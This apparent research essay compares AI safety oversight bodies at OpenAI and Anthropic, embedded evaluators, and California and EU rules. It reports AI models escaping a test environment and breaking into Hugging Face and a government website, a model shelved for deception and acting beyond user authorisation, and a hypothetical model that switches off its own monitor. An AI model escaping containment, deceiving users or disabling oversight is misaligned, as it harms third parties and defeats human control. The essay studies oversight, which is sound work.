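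The committee has used its power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models. He said its requests for more information before a final review had also held up a model many other times, and that there had been no pushback.

This is better evidence of influence than any advisory council at an AI company has produced, but it is unclear how much OpenAI's decisions changed. Kolter's testimony, as quoted in Not For Private Gain, doesn't include the committee's reasons for the two requests or when it made them. The committee might have made OpenAI wait three months against its managers' wishes, or only a week for tests the managers already wanted to finish. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI respects the committee or that it lost little by waiting.

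The committee's requests for information work much like a German works council's right to withhold agreement. If the committee asks how a model behaves in a certain test, managers have to find out before they can release the model. An advisory board could ask the same question, but managers could release the model without answering.

The committee's main weakness is that it depends on the company for information. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI also hasn't published the contract that contains the approval right, so outsiders can't tell which decisions count as "safety and security". When the campaign published its report in September 2026, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. A committee member who votes to delay a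 profitable model may therefore also have to deal with the lost revenue as a director of the company.

The most serious safety incident at OpenAI so far happened during testing, before any release. In July 2026 the company disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that it did not have to be stopped. On 4 July the models crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its cybersecurity tests. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these earlier problems. The committee's right to halt a release does little to prevent harm during testing. Its broader approval right might have covered the decision to resume, but members could have used it only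 if they knew about that decision. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident.

### Paul Christiano joins

Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, is well placed to ask such questions. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded a nonprofit that works on the same problem. Christiano also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, but must stay out of its model evaluations and any of its work that concerns OpenAI. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano is a full director of the foundation but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The appointment therefore seems to meet another of the attorneys general's terms, which gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who serves only the foundation.

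A day after joining OpenAI's board, Christiano warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*).

OpenAI has given Christiano, a prominent critic, a seat on a committee that can block releases. The appointment could look like co-optation, but that power means the seat isn't only for show. A better test will be whether Christiano's presence changes a decision. Christiano asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is hard to do when the committee doesn't publish its decisions.

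### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, less than three weeks after Christiano's appointment, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and telling them what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, and the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

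The public record does not show who made the final decision. Both accounts attribute it to OpenAI, with Jain explaining the reasons, and neither mentions the Safety and Security Committee. There are at least three possibilities:

| Who decided | What the committee's influence would be |
|---|---|
| Managers, on the advice of safety staff | None, unless the committee had set the standard the model failed |
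| The committee, by refusing to approve the model | Considerable, if managers had wanted to release it |
| Managers, because they expected the committee to refuse | Considerable, but invisible in any list of the committee's decisions |

The first is probably the most likely. Jain's reasons were test results that safety staff would have seen first. OpenAI was also under heavy criticism after the Hugging Face incident, so it would have had good reason to mention the committee if the committee had just stopped a dangerous model. But this is only an inference from OpenAI's silence, and dated minutes could easily overturn it.

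Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for what looked like a unilateral decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. That objection is somewhat weaker if the committee made the decision, because its members owe their duty to the nonprofit's mission, although they are also directors of an organisation that holds a very large stake in the company. By mid-November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the AI commentator Zvi noted in *AI #195*.

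### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust instead has power over who makes the decisions. Its trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's board and may not directly hold the company's stock. Anthropic set out the arrangement when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). The seven co-founders hold, through a company they own, a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Ordinary shareholders therefore have almost no control over the board or other major decisions.

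German worker directors with a third of the seats are outvoted whenever the shareholders' representatives vote together. Directors elected by the trust, however, can win any simple-majority vote if they agree. They don't have to do what the trustees want, because directors must use their own judgement.

The trust could have a large influence on the sort of company Anthropic becomes but very little on a particular release. If the trustees learned that Anthropic would release a model in three weeks and thought it was too dangerous, they could try to persuade the directors. If that failed, they could choose different directors at the next opportunity, but by then the model might have been on sale for months.

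Anthropic's safety policy may give the trust a more direct role. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reads the 2026 version as creating veto points for senior executives, the board and the trust when the company's models make big advances, but notes that Anthropic can change the policy at any time. A veto on those terms is much weaker than one in a contract with the company, and even weaker than one negotiated by state attorneys general.

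Critics had also complained that Anthropic hadn't published the agreement that governs the trust, so outsiders couldn't check how secure its power was. The share filing resolves only part of this complaint. Fortune reports that the trust's power has no end date but can be amended. The trust's independence therefore depends heavily on who can amend that power and how large a majority they need. If an amendment takes a vote of stockholders, for example, the founders' special share could matter a lot.

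It is also hard to find a decision that the trust changed. In its best-known delay, Anthropic had its powerful Mythos-class models by February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. In an explanation reprinted in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei says the company waited until it had stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. The trustees may have encouraged the delay, but managers worried about cyberattacks could have made the same decision without them.

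### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. METR's staff can see the unpublished material and tell the public what they conclude from it.

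OpenAI followed on 16 November, making agreements with four organisations. METR is studying alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is examining what happens inside models as they train, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.

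The terms differ considerably between the two companies. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describe METR's position at Anthropic. Apollo's terms at OpenAI are in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*:

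| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims about particular models and periods |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat them like colleagues | Only employees OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest others |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and, usually, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
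| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Disputing redactions | METR can object publicly without revealing the content | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have employee-like access, but critics say OpenAI's terms fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

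The rules on conversations could matter as much as the rules on documents. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team that managers cut a safety test short. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team finds proof elsewhere. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can publicly report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, which works a little like a duty to respond. But readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, which is much less embarrassing than a report of the shortened test.

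Evaluators' funding is another difficulty. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, yet it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to provide a second group of embedded evaluators, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged the problem and said that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture could still criticise Anthropic, but its staff would know that they might lose the work.

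Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank examiner works for someone who can order the bank to change, while an evaluator at an AI company depends on published findings reaching someone with that power. This may be realistic, because California sued OpenAI in the same week as the November agreements, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. With a state already in court, a bad report from an evaluator could be expensive, much as a warning from the whale panel could once threaten Sakhalin Energy's loans.

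### METR's published disagreements

METR has already criticised Anthropic in public. In August 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not with much of the argument for it. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

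METR wrote this review, published on 20 October, under older and stricter terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, but did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR made minor changes, mostly to wording, but kept all its conclusions. That is reassuring, though the possibility of a veto can also make reviewers more cautious as they write. Other companies have insisted on similar control. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

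A second review, on 5 November, drew on much more private information and covered the risk that AI systems will speed up AI research faster than people can keep it safe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. This disagreement is more awkward for Anthropic, because a company that judges for itself whether it has crossed a threshold has an incentive to decide that it hasn't.

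For that review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October, perhaps because METR had started the work earlier. In a passage quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR reported that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. The October reviewers saw less than the November reviewers, but none of their findings were redacted. Deeper access gives evaluators better grounds for their conclusions, but readers may have to take more of those conclusions on trust.

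These reviews may also change what Anthropic writes. In May, after reviewing part of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in the ways that review anticipated. Even if METR's criticism prompted the revision, it influenced how the company describes its risks. Postponing a model or stopping a training run would be a much larger sacrifice for the company.

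### Which body is closest to a joint committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee looked most like a joint committee in its first few months, when Altman, the chief executive, sat on it and it could only recommend. It now has no managers among its members and can block a release, so it is closer to a supervisory board with a veto. Its history doesn't show whether removing managers or adding the veto mattered more. The committee did its first 90-day review while Altman was a member, and in September 2024 OpenAI published the resulting recommendations in five areas and said it was adopting them. But OpenAI might have made the recommended changes anyway, and Kolter's testimony gives too little detail about the two delays for a useful comparison. The committee isn't a good model for an outside stakeholder body, since its members are directors of the organisation that controls the company.

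Anthropic's trust is less like a joint committee. Its trustees choose most of the board of directors, much as a controlling shareholder would, but they do not regularly help prepare the company's decisions.

Embedded evaluators have many of the advantages that supporters claim for joint committees, such as seeing problems early and talking to the people doing the work. OpenAI's well-being council had none of this day-to-day access. But most embedded evaluators assess decisions rather than help make them, so they resemble resident auditors more than committee members.

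Goodfire's work at OpenAI comes closest to shared work on a decision. Its researchers will help monitor and debug models during training. They will share their results mainly with OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish its findings. If they spot a problem halfway through a training run, the two teams can try to fix it together, as the whale scientists and oil company staff did in their task forces. Goodfire's researchers could well change more of what OpenAI does than an evaluator who reports afterwards, but they would find it harder to judge the finished model independently because they helped train it.

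## Whether the influence gap would hold at AI developers

No AI developer is known to have tried an advisory-only board and a joint committee on the same kind of decision. Anyone who predicts which would have more influence therefore has to argue from other companies. The argument needs four premises:

1. In ordinary companies, joint committees change more decisions than advisory-only boards do.
2. They do so because managers and outsiders work together, and not because the committees hold stronger rights or belong to more willing companies.
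3. An AI developer's safety decisions resemble the decisions that those committees changed.
4. Members of an external safety board would affect managers in the same way as the workers, customers and campaigners on those committees.

There is little evidence that joint committees change more decisions, since neither Hansen and Spitzeck nor the Finnish study of worker representatives compared the two kinds of body. The whale panel's task forces are some evidence that working together is the cause, but German works councils change decisions without sharing a committee with managers.

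Someone who was 70% sure of each of the four premises, and thought them independent, should be 24% sure that all of them are true. The conclusion could still be right if some of them are false, because AI developers differ from bus companies in ways that might favour joint committees for other reasons.

### What could make the gap wider

Outsiders can't easily examine a model that a company hasn't released. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, point out that an external board has to rely on public information and what the company chooses to share. Managers may leave information out, send it late or bury it in a long document, sometimes without meaning to.

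In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it sent a message to a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). If even a government can be told this late, an advisory-only board with no right to such information might never hear about a similar incident. Members of a joint committee could at least question the managers responsible at the next meeting.

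Release decisions also come quickly. OpenAI shelved one model in late September 2026 and had released its successor by mid-November. A board that met every three months could have missed the whole episode unless the company chose to call it together at short notice, and Axon's ethics board had only two official meetings a year.

Secrecy probably hurts advisory-only boards more than joint committees. Members of either body would have to keep most details of an unreleased model confidential. An advisory-only board would then lose much of the publicity that can make its advice hard to reject, while a joint committee's members could still argue their case in meetings.

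Competition could narrow the gap because it makes delay more expensive, whoever recommends it. Suppose joint committees would normally change 30 of every 100 decisions and advisory-only boards would change 12. If competition makes half of those changes too expensive, the figures fall to 15 and 6, and the gap shrinks from 18 to 9. Competition would widen the gap only if joint committees were much better than advisory-only boards at finding changes that don't delay a release.

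### What could make it narrower

Few people know how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities, so a developer that needs their help may listen to them however they give their advice. But the largest developers already employ many such people, and Schuett and colleagues think it is unclear how much a board would add at companies that already assess their models thoroughly. The same experts could also sit on a joint committee, so their knowledge narrows the influence gap only if managers would take a letter from them as seriously as a conversation.

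Staff and investors can make an advisory board's warning harder to ignore. Schuett and colleagues list several ways to put pressure on a company without legal power: the board can publish its view, its members can resign, employees can threaten to leave, and shareholders can campaign. Employees' threats to leave are the most serious of these for a company that struggles to hire researchers.

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and the heads of several competitors agreed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Amodei may well have planned his call before Coxon resigned, but the episode shows that safety warnings from staff get wide attention. An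 outside board could use that attention, and members of an advisory-only board may be freer to do so than members of a joint committee, who would be criticising a plan they had helped to write.

### What the law requires

Laws might also narrow the gap if developers risked trouble with a regulator for ignoring their advisers. California's SB 53 is one candidate. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) places the heaviest duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess those risks and how it reviews the assessments when deciding whether to release a model.

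None of these duties requires a developer to have an outside board, let alone follow its advice. The advocacy group ARI, which wants stricter rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law requires no outside verification, sets no minimum standard and lets a company drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The criticism is broadly right, although the company must publish a justification for any material change within 30 days.

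Advice could still matter in two ways under SB 53. If a developer promised in its framework to consult an outside board before each release, skipping the board would break the law and could lead to a civil penalty. Axon's promise to consult its board about new products had no such legal backing. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A written warning from a board would make it harder for managers to claim later that they had reasonably thought a model was safe.

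Advisers who report a danger themselves may have less protection than employees. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, but the law refers to reports from "covered employees", which may not include outside advisers.

The European Union comes closer to asking about outside advice directly. Developers can follow its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter requires a developer to state "whether and, if so, by what process" input from outsiders influences its decisions to develop, release or use a model. This requires only disclosure, so a developer could truthfully answer that outside input has no influence. But the disclosure would make it awkward for a developer to advertise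 an advisory board that had no part in such decisions.

The code separately requires independent outside evaluation. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can avoid this only by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it couldn't appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer must also send a safety report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* by the law firm BCLP.

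| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Developer describes how it uses third parties | Required, with two exemptions |
| Outside advice | No specific duty | Developer states whether and how it affects decisions |
| Before release | Publish a summary of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them | Complete a full risk assessment and report to the AI Office |
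| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Report within two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, or five for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Enforcement | Civil penalties | The code is optional, but the AI Act is not |

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). If a board's objections reached the Commission, it could therefore play the role that lenders once played for the whale panel. Regulators can use a dated recommendation more easily than an objection raised in a meeting and later dropped, so the laws probably help advisory-only boards slightly more than joint committees.

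Newer measures mostly rely on auditors and company directors. California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate who may audit AI systems. They don't require developers to have an audit, but one lets an audit help reduce a company's liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

On 29 September, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord. They agreed that each company should have an external auditor and an independent committee of directors to make sure managers fix what the auditor finds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* reports that the accord has no penalties and no supervising agency. Australia plans to make independent evaluation of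 the most advanced models mandatory.

### Experts, and a yes or no on release

The comparison with ordinary companies may not hold because of who would sit on a safety board. The Finnish worker representatives could offer managers their colleagues' cooperation as well as information, while an expert on biological weapons can offer only knowledge or criticism. A safety board also has no obvious group to represent, since a catastrophe could harm almost anyone.

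Decisions to release an AI model are also harder to revisit than decisions about bus equipment. A bus company that rejects a better ramp this year can buy it next year, so passengers on a joint committee can gradually get much of what they want. The decision to release a model is often a single yes or no, and a developer can't take back a model that people have downloaded. Outsiders could improve a dozen of a developer's policies over two years and still fail to stop its most important release.

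This difference is easy to exaggerate. Schuett and colleagues describe staged release, in which a developer releases a smaller model first and a larger one only if people don't seriously misuse the first. A developer can also keep a model on its own servers, check who its customers are and cut off those who misuse it. Outsiders who helped plan a release might win conditions like these even if managers would have rejected a request to cancel it.

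Developers also make many safety decisions before a release. The EU code requires lighter tests at chosen points throughout a model's life, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing. Decisions about what to test, how to monitor a model and when to interrupt its training look much like the policy and monitoring work of ordinary joint committees. The premise that the decisions are alike is therefore reasonable for this earlier work, but weak for the final decision to release a model.

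### What each design assumes

Schuett and colleagues list several options for designing an AI ethics board. In one, a company signs a contract with a separate organisation, and the contract makes the board's decisions binding. Even then, the board couldn't physically stop a release, and at worst the company would be legally liable for breaking the contract. The company's directors might also keep the right to overrule the board, for example by a majority as large as the board's. The researchers think binding boards would probably be more effective, but they expect many companies to resist giving up so much power.

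Another of their options resembles a joint committee. Some board members could act as liaisons, attending the meetings of research teams or of the company's directors. They would learn how the company works and get to know its staff, while the board stayed outside it. The premise is that a board needs information as well as power.

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, two members of Meta's Oversight Board, propose that AI companies set up bodies that can make some binding decisions. The companies would respond publicly to those decisions and to any recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos also want funding that the company can't withdraw, fixed terms for members and published reasons. They criticise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust for its secrecy and its trustees' one-year terms.

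Yoshino has since said on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026) that the Oversight Board's largest impact had come from its recommendations. Many of the binding rulings corrected obvious mistakes, while the recommendations addressed their causes. As a board member, Yoshino has reasons to speak well of the recommendations, but had joined the board caring mainly about binding power.

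The same interview contains the best argument for keeping that power. The board once ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, appeared to threaten political opponents. Meta had disagreed, and board members feared that Hun Sen would throw Facebook out of the country, but the company complied. It might well have rejected a recommendation to remove the video.

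The proposal would need some changes to work for AI models. The Oversight Board's usual 90 days for a ruling would be too long for most releases. A public explanation of why a model is dangerous might also have to omit dangerous details. Yoshino doubts that AI companies will set up such boards until a crisis forces them to, as one forced Meta to.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a shared body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Their model is FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier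 AI* (2026). Nobody has said how it would enforce these standards. The companies were also considering whether the body should test models itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

A shared body makes the most sense if competition is the main reason developers reject advice to wait. If every developer has to pass the same test, none loses its lead by waiting. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposes industry-wide coordination, and Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

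The Oversight Board's history suggests another difficulty. Yoshino says other companies refused to join it partly because they worried about confidentiality and didn't want to give Meta the credit. They could also read its published opinions for free. If competitors founded a body together, no single company would get the credit, but they would still have to trust the body with their secrets.

| Design | Where its influence would come from | Main weakness |
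|---|---|---|
| Binding board with liaisons | Legal power and inside information | Few companies would agree to it |
| Binding decisions and public answers | Legal power and publicity | Too slow and too public for some releases |
| Shared standards body | Making competitors wait too | No settled powers, and some competitors stay out |

### Whether managers would compromise the board

Critics of joint committees object that people can't properly judge managers they work with every week. Outsiders who approved a test in March will be reluctant to call it inadequate in June, especially if that would embarrass colleagues they have come to like. Schuett and colleagues see a similar problem with boards made up of company employees. These boards can get information more easily, but find it much harder to oppose what the company wants.

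A new California law, AB 1405, addresses this danger by barring AI auditors from evaluating their own earlier work. Under such a rule, an outsider who had helped a developer design its safety tests presumably could not audit them.

Supporters can reply that independence doesn't help a board much if it hears about a problem too late. They can also reduce the danger by letting the outsiders meet alone, or by having managers attend without a vote. A more convincing answer is to have one group work with the engineers and another judge the finished model. But this largely accepts the objection, because it means the joint committee shouldn't make the final decision. It also requires twice as many experts, and the field already has too few.

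### One release, three bodies

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 June. In mid-May, its staff will test the model and discover that it sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. Engineers could fix this for $20 million without delaying the release if they started in March. If they start in mid-May, the release will be six weeks late and the company will lose $240 million.

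Managers think the fix would remove a 1% chance of an incident that would cost the company $10 billion, so the fix is worth $100 million to them. The incident would cost other people another $40 billion, so the fix is worth $500 million to everyone together. With no outside body, managers would learn of the flaw in May and release the model anyway, because waiting would cost the company more than the fix is worth to it.

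An advisory-only board meets in May, reads a summary of the test and recommends a delay. Its members can't publish the result, but they could resign if the company refused, which would cost it $50 million in bad publicity. Together with the $100 million benefit of the fix, that comes to $150 million, less than the $240 million cost of the delay, so the company releases the model. The total would rise to $250 million, enough to justify the delay, if the board persuaded managers that the chance of an incident was 2%, or if its members were free to publish their warning and this raised the cost of refusing to $150 million.

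An outside member of a joint committee sees the test schedule in March and asks why the monitoring test comes so late. Engineers run it early, find the flaw and fix it for $20 million, which managers are happy to spend. The company releases a safer model on 1 June. But if the flaw appears only after training, the committee learns about it in May, like everyone else. The outside members can argue for a delay, but managers can overrule them, which leaves them in much the same position as the advisory-only board.

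A board with a veto can block the May release and force the six-week delay, even if managers still think the risk is worth taking. Managers who expect a refusal might also run the test in March without being asked. However, the board has to know how serious the flaw is. If the managers' summary calls it minor, the board may approve the model.

| | Test could find the flaw in March | Flaw appears only in May | Managers' summary plays down the flaw |
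|---|---|---|---|
| No outside body | Release with the flaw | Release with the flaw | Release with the flaw |
| Advisory-only board | Probably release with the flaw | Probably release with the flaw | Release with the flaw |
| Joint committee | Early fix, release on time | Probably release with the flaw | Members may notice, but can't stop the release |
| Board with a veto | Early fix if managers expect a refusal, otherwise a delay | Delay | Release with the flaw |

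The joint committee does clearly better than the advisory board only when someone can find the flaw early. Even then, the company could have got the same result by showing its advisory board the test schedule in March.

A shared standard could change the decision without any of these boards. If competitors had to pass the same monitoring test, the six-week delay might cost the company $90 million instead of $240 million. Managers think the fix is worth $100 million, so they would then choose to wait.

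The veto looks good in this example partly because the danger is real and mostly threatens other people. If the chance of an incident were only 0.1%, the fix would be worth $50 million to everyone combined, but a board that insisted on it in May would cost the company $240 million.
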